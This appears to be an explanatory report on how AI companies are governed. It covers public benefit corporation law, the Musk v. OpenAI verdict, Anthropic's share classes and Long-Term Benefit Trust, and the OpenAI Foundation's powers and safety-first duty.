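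### Balancing compared with stricter duties

A company can accept a stricter obligation by giving its mission priority on specified issues, as OpenAI does on safety and security. A charity's duty is stricter still, because its directors owe their duties to its purpose and have no stockholders' interests to weigh against it.

When deciding whether to release the model that would make fraud easier, directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh the $5 billion against the harm to fraud victims. Under a rule that puts safety first, they would have to ignore the money when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. They would still have to judge how serious the risk was, and a board keen to release the model might describe fraud as a product problem rather than a safety question. A charity's directors may consider the $5 billion only as a way to advance the charity's purpose, for example by paying for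 research. They could still approve the release if they honestly believed it served that purpose.

The people who can enforce these duties also differ. According to *Amoral Drift*, typically only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue over its directors' duties. An attorney general doesn't need to own stock and has no investment to protect. Who can enforce a priority rule depends on where the company wrote it. If the rule is in an agreement with a state, the state can enforce it. If it is only in the charter, stockholders may try to enforce it, but section 367 doesn't settle whether they would need to own $2 million of stock, because that threshold covers suits over the balancing requirement.

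The attorneys general of California and Delaware both oversee the OpenAI Foundation. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, therefore thinks it matters little that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. He told Gioino that the states still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. But the attorneys general can also agree to relax the obligations they enforce. Fried said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify their October 2025 agreement if its structure makes a stock market listing difficult.

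### How a company can remove its mission clause

Delaware's default rules give a PBC's directors and stockholders four main ways to change the mission clause or move the business somewhere the clause doesn't apply.

| Route | Effect on the mission clause | Default approval |
|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | The company rewrites or deletes it | Board and a majority of outstanding votes |
| Merger | The surviving company's charter may not contain it | Board and a majority of outstanding votes |
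| Conversion | The company becomes another kind of business or moves to another state's law | Board and a majority of outstanding votes |
| Dissolution | The company closes, and stockholders receive what is left after debts | Board and a majority of outstanding votes, or every voting stockholder in writing |

Leaving PBC status used to be harder. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a copy of the earlier code, lists a section 363 on the votes required for "certain amendments and mergers". That section required two-thirds of the outstanding stock to delete or change the public benefit, or to merge into a company that lacked one. Delaware repealed it in 2020, lowering the default to a majority of the outstanding stock. If holders of 20% of the votes don't vote, supporters of removing the public benefit now need just over 62.5% of the votes cast, compared with more than 83% before.

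The repeal also made it easier to become a PBC. One argument for it is that a company may be more willing to adopt a public purpose if its stockholders know they can later drop it. But founders who want a lasting mission now have to add their own protections, such as the extra rules on amendments in Anthropic's charter.

Section 363 now bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC, so a charity organized that way can't simply merge into the PBC it controls. When a charity closes, its assets must go to other charitable uses, whereas a dissolved PBC's model weights, or the money from selling them, could go to its stockholders.

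According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. The new holder could then choose most of the directors, and might choose people who gave the mission very little weight. Stockholders could sue over that, but would face the same difficulty in proving that the balance was unreasonable.

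### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor can enforce a charity's founding purpose when its directors and the attorney general don't. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018, and started the rival developer xAI in 2023. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission and profited from doing so.

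A donor usually can't sue a charity merely because he dislikes what it does later. Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, in which the recipient must use property for a particular charitable purpose. If they had, he could claim to be enforcing the terms of his own donation. Finet, writing for the legal website FindLaw, puts the gifts at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts them at about $44 million.

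Musk brought claims for breach of charitable trust, for unjust enrichment, and against Microsoft for aiding and abetting the breach. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* put the damages he sought at more than $180 billion, and Finet put them at $150 billion. According to Capital Brief, he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind OpenAI's conversion. Those orders would have gone well beyond a fine and could have changed who controlled OpenAI's models.

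OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, then worth roughly $200 billion, as evidence that the charity had done well. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling its Picassos, according to the Daily Journal. This is a fair objection to citing the stake's value, because a charity whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity could become very rich and still lose its influence over how the AI is built.

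Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial in Oakland despite doubts about Musk's right to sue. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk could not sue over harm he had suffered before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third.

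The jury never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke its terms, so the verdict sets no precedent on whether a donor in his position can enforce a founding purpose. It does show that when a charity changes over several years, as OpenAI did, a donor who waits to see whether it has really abandoned its purpose may miss the deadline to sue. The University of Western Australia's commentary on the verdict, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, also takes the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules.

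Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that he might struggle, according to Fortune (2026), and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. In the summer of 2026, International Business Times still reported only that Musk had vowed to appeal. xAI had by then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but in a separate case about trade secrets. Winning on the time limit alone would not give Musk control of anything, because a court would still have to decide whether there was a trust and whether OpenAI had breached it.

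### Whether profit wears the mission down

Even a clause that nobody removes may lose its influence. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". In their account, a bidder offers stockholders a high price for a company and plans to raise profits by dropping its costly commitments. Each small stockholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, because one person's shares will hardly affect the outcome. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and drop the commitments first.

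This version of the argument doesn't fit Anthropic well, because a bidder can't win control by buying shares from the public while the founders and the trust hold their special votes. *Amoral Drift* describes a different source of pressure, "superstakeholders", who are employees and suppliers that own valuable stakes in the company and also provide something it can't do without. Ordinary stockholders can only vote or sell, but a group of researchers with stock can also threaten to leave, and a cloud provider with stock can threaten to withhold computing power.

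The main example in *Amoral Drift* is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit's board reversed it within days after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, even though the directors had no stockholders to satisfy. The chapter concludes that organizing OpenAI as a PBC would probably not have prevented the reversal, because the form does nothing to reduce the company's dependence on its staff and suppliers. That seems right, though the chapter admits that its account of events inside OpenAI is speculative, and a single crisis is weak evidence that drift is inevitable.

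Roberto Tallarita, also at Harvard Law School, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In 2020 he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors favor stockholders because investors appoint them and often tie their pay to the share price, as Fried and Reiter (2026) summarize in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. This argument is weaker where a trust or a foundation appoints most of the board. But in 2023 Tallarita argued more broadly, in discussing OpenAI, that a company that needs huge investments will struggle to restrain the profit motive whatever its structure. Even directors who are free to refuse investors' demands may need more money from those investors later.

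Defenders of the PBC form make the more limited claim that directors need legal room to put the mission ahead of money when they want to. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who worked on Anthropic's structure, emphasize that a PBC's board can pursue both profit and the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. He argued that directors who thought Musk was the wrong owner would still have had to accept his offer, because the price was so far above their advisers' valuation. At a PBC, they could also have considered the effect on the public.

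Critics reply that the business judgment rule already gives ordinary directors most of this discretion, and for a pause they are largely right. An ordinary company's board could defend a six-week delay by saying it avoids lawsuits and protects the company's reputation. The PBC form matters more when the company is for sale, as in Gadinis's example, or when directors can't honestly claim that a sacrifice will pay off for stockholders, because it lets them give their real reason. But directors may not want to use that freedom, so this defense of the PBC form doesn't really answer the drift argument, which is about what directors will choose under pressure.

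The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against the strongest version of that argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays that they said were costly. But the pauses don't show that the mission clauses led to those decisions. Executives may have feared regulators or another security breach, and an ordinary company could have done the same.

Fried and Reiter accept that a mission's guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. They see the attempt to dismiss Altman as an example, because he returned, most of the directors lost their seats, and safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. *Amoral Drift* treats the same episode as a sign that the board was too weak. The two readings are compatible, since a board can have full legal power to dismiss someone and still badly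 misjudge whether the company will accept it.

*Amoral Drift* suggests changing the financial incentives of people with a stake in the company. A developer could give employees more stock if it met safety goals over three years, and less if accidents happened. But a researcher's work might cause harm long after that, and whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay. A company could also borrow on terms that penalize it for abandoning its mission. One proposed bond needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another kind of cheap debt turns into stock if the founders give up the mission, which reduces everyone else's share. The company could use the borrowed money to pay staff and suppliers who would otherwise want stock. But lenders would have to accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and *Amoral Drift* suggests there are probably too few of them to fund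 a frontier developer.

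## Counting seats and votes at Anthropic

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put its mission ahead of profit, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. At Anthropic, two bodies choose most of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created in 2023, holds a single share that lets it elect some of them. The Founder LLC, a limited liability company that the seven co-founders own, holds another single share, which carries just over half the votes on matters put to stockholders in general. Neither share earns its holder any money.

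### The five share classes

The table below follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026. The restriction on selling the Class T share and the terms on which the Class F share ends come from press accounts of the company's filings.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes | Does not convert |
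| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale or transfer to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None | None reported; the trust cannot sell it |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | None | None reported; the company takes it back without payment after founder control ends |
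| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | None reported |

About 44% of Anthropic's shares will carry no general vote after the listing. Dagens PS's *Om nio dagar noteras Anthropic*, a Swedish report on the amended prospectus of 10 November, gives a total of about 13.1 billion shares, of which 5.7 billion are non-voting Class N shares. Amazon and Google are among the main holders of Class N.

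When a partner sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares convert to Class A and gain votes. This doesn't weaken the founders, because the Class F share has no fixed number of votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, that number is recalculated under the charter on the date set for each vote. With 7.4 billion Class A votes outstanding, the Founder LLC casts about 7.43 billion. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Founder LLC would cast about 8.43 billion without buying anything.

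Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, compares the founders' share to an arrangement at the software company Palantir. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic says its structure has no direct precedent among public companies. Both descriptions can be right, because founders have kept control of listed companies before but have not usually shared it with a trust that elects directors and has no financial stake.

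### How four founders win a stockholder vote

The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Each has one vote on how the LLC votes its Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although people often call him a co-founder, according to the prospectus.

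The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, which each can vote as they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each has roughly 240 million left after selling about 3.4 million in the listing. Together they hold some 1.67 billion shares, including a small number of options and stock awards. That is about 13% of the 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the listing, a total given in International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. Their stake falls to about 9% if one also counts all the shares Anthropic may have to issue to staff and others, so "about 10%" is a fair rough figure.

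In the next table, the voting figures for the founders and for buyers in the listing come from Dagens PS, and the rest follow from the share counts.

| Holder | Share of the money | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC | 0% | 50.1% |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 13% | 11.2% |
| Buyers in the listing | 6% | 5.5% |
| Other Class A holders | 37% | 33.2% |
| Class N holders | 44% | 0% |
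| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 0% | 0% |

If four founders support a proposal and the other three oppose it along with every other stockholder, the four win by 56.5% to 43.5%. They direct the Founder LLC's 50.1% of the vote and have about 6.4% through their own shares, although they own only about 7% of the shares. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they will generally be unable to change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

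The exception is when the founders can't reach a majority among themselves. Libnanews reports that the Class F votes are then generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. Suppose one founder abstains and the other six divide three against three. If 60% of the Class A votes are for the proposal, 60% of the Class F votes are counted for it too, and it passes. Public investors could therefore decide the outcome, but only when the founders have no majority.

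Dario Amodei therefore doesn't control the stockholder vote alone. He needs the votes of three other founders, while Elon Musk, as The Straits Times notes, holds the concentrated power at SpaceX himself. But the seven founders probably won't divide often, since they have worked together closely for years and all left OpenAI to start Anthropic. A minority of founders can also block some decisions, because those require more than a simple majority inside the Founder LLC.

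### Three directors, three directors and a seventh

Anthropic's board has seven seats. In the October filing, Anthropic states that the Class T directors will make up a majority of the authorized seats, which means at least four. According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, however, the trust elects only three directors, and stockholders in general, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

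The most likely explanation is that the seventh director counts as a Class T director but is subject to special rules. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors, which leaves room for an exception. On this reading, the trust formally has four seats but can freely fill only three. The Associated Press count is the better guide to what would happen in a dispute, because the trust can't rely on the vote of a director it can't appoint or remove alone.

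The committee's membership depends on a stock exchange rule. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts a controlled company, in which a single holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority, according to UA.News. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee, which can reject the trust's choice for the seat that completes that majority.

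Anthropic has not made full use of the exemption. Only independent directors sit on its audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express, and most of the full board is independent.

Business Standard reported that one of the board's seven seats was vacant in September, but did not identify which one. With six directors, the board could split three to three, in which case the motion would fail.

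A tied board vote helps the executives on matters they can decide themselves, and the trust's directors on matters that require the board's approval. If Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a model for release, and the trust's three directors propose to stop it, the other three directors can defeat the motion by voting against it. The release then goes ahead because the executives had the authority to approve it. But if Amodei wants to loosen the Responsible Scaling Policy, which only the board can change, a tie leaves the old policy in force.

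Releases are on the first of those lists, so the founders may be in no hurry to fill the seat if the trust nominates someone they expect to oppose them. The trust has more reason to compromise on a candidate the committee will accept. Once appointed, the seventh director would be the hardest director to remove, since neither the trust nor the committee can do it alone. The director would therefore be an independent tie-breaker, but one the founders had already approved.

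Either group of three can also stop an incomplete board from acting. A quorum is four directors under the default rule, so if one seat is empty and three directors stay away, the others can't hold a valid vote. Executives would keep running the company in the meantime.

### Dismissing the chief executive, selling the company and stopping a model

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei. A company spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit interprets the 2026 prospectus the same way. The board decides on dismissal, which takes four votes if all seven directors attend.

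Suppose the trustees have lost confidence in him over safety. They would first try to persuade the three directors they elect, and could replace any who refused with people who agreed, as long as the new directors made up their own minds once in office. That would produce three votes. The trustees would still need the seventh director, whom they can't replace without the nominating committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, likewise told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

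The other founders have more influence over Amodei's seat on the board than over his job. If stockholders in general elect him as a director, as seems likely, four founders could use the Class F share to vote him off the board, but he would still be chief executive. To remove him from that job, they would need the votes of the three directors elected by the general vote and at least one other director. The trust and a majority of the founders could together dismiss him fairly easily, which is probably the only realistic route while the Class F share exists.

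Selling Anthropic through a merger requires approval from both the board and a majority of the stockholder votes. Four founders can block a merger that every director supports, because the rest of the stockholders have at most 49.9% of the votes. The same four founders can also provide the stockholder majority by themselves, unless the Founder LLC requires more than four votes for a sale. The trust's three directors can't stop a sale if the other four directors support it, but they can block one with a tied vote if the seventh seat is empty.

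A bidder could try to bypass the board by offering to buy shares directly from stockholders. Even if every holder of Class A stock accepted, the bidder would have only 49.9% of the general vote, and the trust would still elect its directors. According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its structure makes unwanted mergers and offers like this harder. Dagens PS reports that its status as a public benefit corporation can also make a hostile bid easier to reject.

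People inside the company can stop a release much more easily, because the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve it and the board can overrule them. The trustees vote only on a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals, and the board can change the policy that gives them this vote. The Founder LLC has no vote on releases.

The same people can order retraining. The trustees can't tell engineers to remove a dangerous ability or make Claude more cautious, but they can choose directors who would support such an order. The founders have more direct influence through their jobs, not their votes. Kaplan is the chief science officer, McCandlish the chief architect and Brown the chief compute officer, and Olah leads research into what happens inside the models. Any of them could probably affect a training run long before the board considered it.

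### How stockholders could override the trust before the listing

Anthropic gave the trust its board seats gradually. In December 2023 the trust elected one of five directors, and it was eventually due to elect three. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TheWrap already put the company's total fundraising at $7 billion in 2023, so the fundraising condition was likely to trigger the step before the 2027 date.

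Stockholders could still change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. The required share reportedly went as high as 85%. Anthropic defended this by saying that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting if it went wrong. This is a reasonable worry about any body that chooses its own members and can't be voted out. The trustees might become careless, or interpret the mission in a way nobody else at the company shared.

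At a threshold of 85%, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could save the trust by refusing to agree. Outsiders could not assess how strong this protection was while Anthropic kept the details private, because it largely depended on which shares counted toward the threshold and how many of them belonged to a few investors. Critics pointed out that the company had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

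### How founders and employees can override it now

The listing changed who could override the trust. Mowshowitz, after reading the October filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. The employees' power to do so presumably comes from their Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. According to Business Standard, The Information reported in September that these shares would break ties on some corporate questions.

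Under Delaware law, a class of shares can normally block a charter amendment that harms it. Drafters can avoid this veto by writing the override into the terms of the special share from the start. If the share's powers last only until a specified vote removes them, that vote applies the charter without amending it, so the holder cannot block it.

The founders would gain most from an override. If the Class T share lost its powers and the charter made no other arrangement for its seats, stockholders in general would elect all seven directors. The Founder LLC has 50.1% of that vote, so four people could choose the whole board. They could then approve a sale, keep or dismiss the chief executive, and change the company's safety policy without the support of anyone outside their group.

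It is hard to judge how much the employees would restrain the founders. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they were worried about AI, and they might refuse to help weaken a body that exists to protect the mission. A public campaign for their votes would at least bring the dispute into the open. But their managers include the founders, and many employees own stock or options that could lose value if the trust forced a long pause. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff sided with him. An employee vote is a better check on founders who openly abandon the mission than on founders who can present the trustees as a threat to the company.

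### What happens when the founders leave

According to Libnanews, the founders' control starts to end when the Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The arrangement can end earlier if the Founder LLC dissolves. The September report in Business Standard added that founders would also have to keep a minimum number of shares to count as eligible.

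Suppose four founders have already left and a fifth resigns on 1 March 2030, leaving two. The 90 days end on 30 May 2030, and the 450 days that follow end on 23 August 2031. If nothing else ends the arrangement sooner, the Class F share would remain for almost 18 months after the resignation. The delay gives the company time to prepare, but it leaves very few people in control of a majority of the general vote. With three founders remaining, any two could direct 50.1% of the vote, though on their present holdings they would own less than 4% of the shares.

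Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary Class A stockholders decide general questions and fill the seats that the trust doesn't control. They still can't take over the board quickly. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election each year. Under Delaware's default rules, stockholders can remove directors on such a board only for serious misconduct or another legal cause. Most large American companies have moved toward electing every director each year, because staggered terms protect directors who ignore investors.

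The trust becomes much stronger at this point. Its share has no end date, and Dagens PS reports that after the founders have gone, it will take 85% of the Class A votes to restrict the trust's power against the trustees' will. Mowshowitz even says the trust will then run the company, though it would still do so by choosing directors.

The founders' stock could protect the trust even after they leave. At the listing, they held about 23% of the Class A shares. If they kept those shares and all opposed a change, its supporters could not reach 85%. But the founders' percentage would shrink as partners sold Class N shares and the buyers gained votes. If every Class N share turned into Class A, the same holdings would come to about 13%, and the founders would need a few other stockholders to oppose the change with them. Stockholders who never vote might be enough if the 85% applies to all Class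 A votes, not just those cast.

The Class T share could also disappear or pass to a new holder. Anthropic says in its filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A new holder would take over the trust's seats but could not release the directors from the mission clause. If the share lapsed, the founders would fill its seats under the default rule while they held the Class F share. After that, Class A stockholders would fill them, a few seats at a time.

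### The trustees and the directors they choose

The trust is meant to have five trustees, who vote their share as a unit. They may not own stock in Anthropic. Under the design Morley and colleagues describe, Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. Investors, employees and the public do not vote on the trustees.

Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has led global health organizations, chairs the trust. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. The trust also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. According to Anthropic, Shah said at the time that the trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in competition between nations.

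These trustees are impressive, but running large institutions is a different skill from judging whether a model is safe to train. In 2023 the trustees also included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and is well known for technical work on AI safety. Mowshowitz argues that the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the best-known recent appointments fit his description. The trustees can partly make up for this by demanding an outside review of a Risk Report, but they would first have to notice that something in the report looked wrong.

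Much of what they know comes from regular company briefings and from Risk Reports that usually arrive after the executives have decided. Each report comes with employees' comments, and reading these may be the best way for them to learn of a disagreement that the final version played down.

The directors the trust appoints may matter more than the trustees, since only these directors can vote on a model. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and Daniela Amodei praised his experience of bringing new technology to people safely in a heavily regulated industry. Drug companies routinely halt trials when patients come to harm, so he probably has more experience than most directors with decisions that resemble pausing a model.

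Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. A committee of two can question staff for longer than a full board could. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no separate role in approving models, so its influence depends mainly on whether it can persuade the other directors.

The ban on owning stock applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. The trust also chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and the board's lead independent director. According to Financial Express, he has 9,410 shares through stock awards, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the listing. He would not keep the fund's gains, which are for charity, but a long pause could cost the causes he supports a lot of money. A strictly disinterested director would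 not have that concern.

### The designers' case and the critics' case

Anthropic's lawyers designed the trust to avoid a crisis like OpenAI's. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. At the time, OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. Anthropic has a more ordinary board, whose members owe duties to stockholders as well as to the mission, and the trust does not manage the company directly.

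On this view, the trust's distance from daily decisions is an advantage. Trustees who could fire the chief executive themselves might do so suddenly, on poor information, and lose the staff the next day. Because they choose directors instead, they have to work through people who attend board meetings, see the accounts and face the consequences of a bad decision. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the company wanted stability above all. But she was less confident than Israel and thought something like the Altman crisis could happen at Anthropic.

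It is less likely now than when she said so. In 2023 the trust was due to elect three of five directors, a majority. Today it can freely choose three of seven, and the founders have a say over the seventh. Without a majority it can freely choose, the trust is weaker and a sudden dismissal is harder. That is an improvement if the main danger is a rash board, but a loss if the main danger is a chief executive who won't stop, because the earlier majority could have stopped him.

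The defense of the present arrangement therefore depends a good deal on the founders. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and some evidence supports this. They left OpenAI to build a company more focused on safety, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They can use their votes to refuse investors who want a faster release or a sale. But at $74 a share, the middle of the price range for the listing, each founder's stock is worth almost $18 billion. Even after giving away 80% of that, each would keep more than $3 billion, so they are far from the disinterested guardians the trust was supposed to provide.

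Investors have the opposite complaint. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor who specializes in valuing companies, wrote in October that the voting structure in effect leaves public investors powerless, according to Dagens PS. In his view, large funds could protest by staying out of the listing or remain passive, and Anthropic had already worked out that they would do the latter. Early demand fits that view, since orders covered the whole offering on the day Anthropic announced its price range. Buyers evidently did not think the trust or the founders threatened their money enough to stay away, though they may simply have expected the price to rise.

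Critics who call the trust weak are currently right. While the founders remain united, the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive or stop an ordinary release, and they can't keep their own powers if the employees side with the founders against them. They can still replace three directors, deny the founders a board made up entirely of allies, and make a dispute public by removing a director. A founder planning something reckless would have to consider how that would look to customers, staff and regulators.

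As far as is publicly known, the trust has never removed a director. The trustees may have had no reason to, because a cautious trust would probably have welcomed the company's pauses in 2026. A release that the founders badly wanted and the trustees opposed would be a harder case. If a board seat falls vacant before such a dispute, the nomination would be an early sign of how the two sides get along, because it would show whether the trust will choose someone likely to disagree with the founders.

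## Testing the nonprofit's control of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells ChatGPT. Anthropic's trust does not have this power over Anthropic's board. But almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board, so they mostly supervise themselves. The Foundation's control therefore depends on its legal powers and on whether these directors would use them against a company they also direct.

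### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors' returns were capped, and profits above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, which also managed the subsidiary. Investors could not change the nonprofit's board. Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023) reported that only directors could elect or remove directors under the nonprofit's bylaws. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and soon took him back.

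In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of public-interest lawyers, former OpenAI employees and other critics, argued in *An Open Letter* (2025) that control over how AGI is developed was so important to the charity's purpose that giving it up would violate its duty to the public.

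Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started reviewing OpenAI's plans two months before the proposal and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI attributed the decision to civic leaders and to its discussions with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general more of the credit, citing their "engagement and prompting". In October 2025 Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

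The table follows a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | From 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority stockholder's rights | Appoints the directors and has approval rights on safety and security |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, balance on the rest |
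| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not mentioned | No special right |

The restructuring left the nonprofit much richer but with less direct control. Its board could previously give the business orders on any subject, but now it has to work through the company's directors, except on safety and security.

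### What the special shares do

The Foundation's power to choose the company's directors comes from its Class N common stock, which is unrelated to the non-voting Class N shares that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint directors while the Foundation holds this stock. The board can also remove directors, and only it can decide to give up the stock.

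Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, but others can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's charter, stockholders can do so by a two-thirds vote. The other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months, which is three directors on a board of nine. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, by contrast, described both appointment and removal as exclusive to the Foundation.

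Stockholders could use this vote to remove a director who keeps delaying profitable models. But they couldn't choose the replacement, and the Foundation could appoint someone with the same views. Not For Private Gain argues that the vote weakens the Foundation. It probably does, slightly, because a director worried about being removed may be more careful about upsetting investors.

The memorandum also lists actions that the company can't take without the Foundation's written approval:

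- changing its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- selling itself or any material assets
- issuing more Class N stock, or new stock that votes on the election of directors
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder more than others

Class B stock, which the company can issue to pay for acquisitions, is an exception. The exception would be unnecessary if Class B stockholders had no say over directors, so they may be able to vote to remove them. The protections are still strong. A hostile majority of stockholders couldn't enlarge the board and fill the new seats, as the founder of the invented company Fulmar could, because the Foundation would fill them.

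The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to the biggest changes: a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that ends or materially weakens the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice is valid only if it includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, but three weeks is enough time to go to court. Delaware's attorney general must also get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

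Under these terms, neither state gets advance notice of a model's release. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet him twice a year, so his office may hear about a release in those meetings.

### A stricter rule for safety and a committee to apply it

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. Under the California memorandum, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and the company's charter must include this rule.

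Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid, and delaying its release by three months would cost $3 billion. Under the rule, the directors can't count the $3 billion as a loss to stockholders. But directors who want to release the model could still argue that a delay would harm the mission, either by letting a less careful rival take the lead or by depriving OpenAI of revenue it needs for safety research.

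The rule's scope is also unclear. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum includes all decisions of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so the committee may be able to bring a disputed matter under the rule by taking it up. The memorandum doesn't mention lobbying, where a company's profits and its mission can easily conflict.

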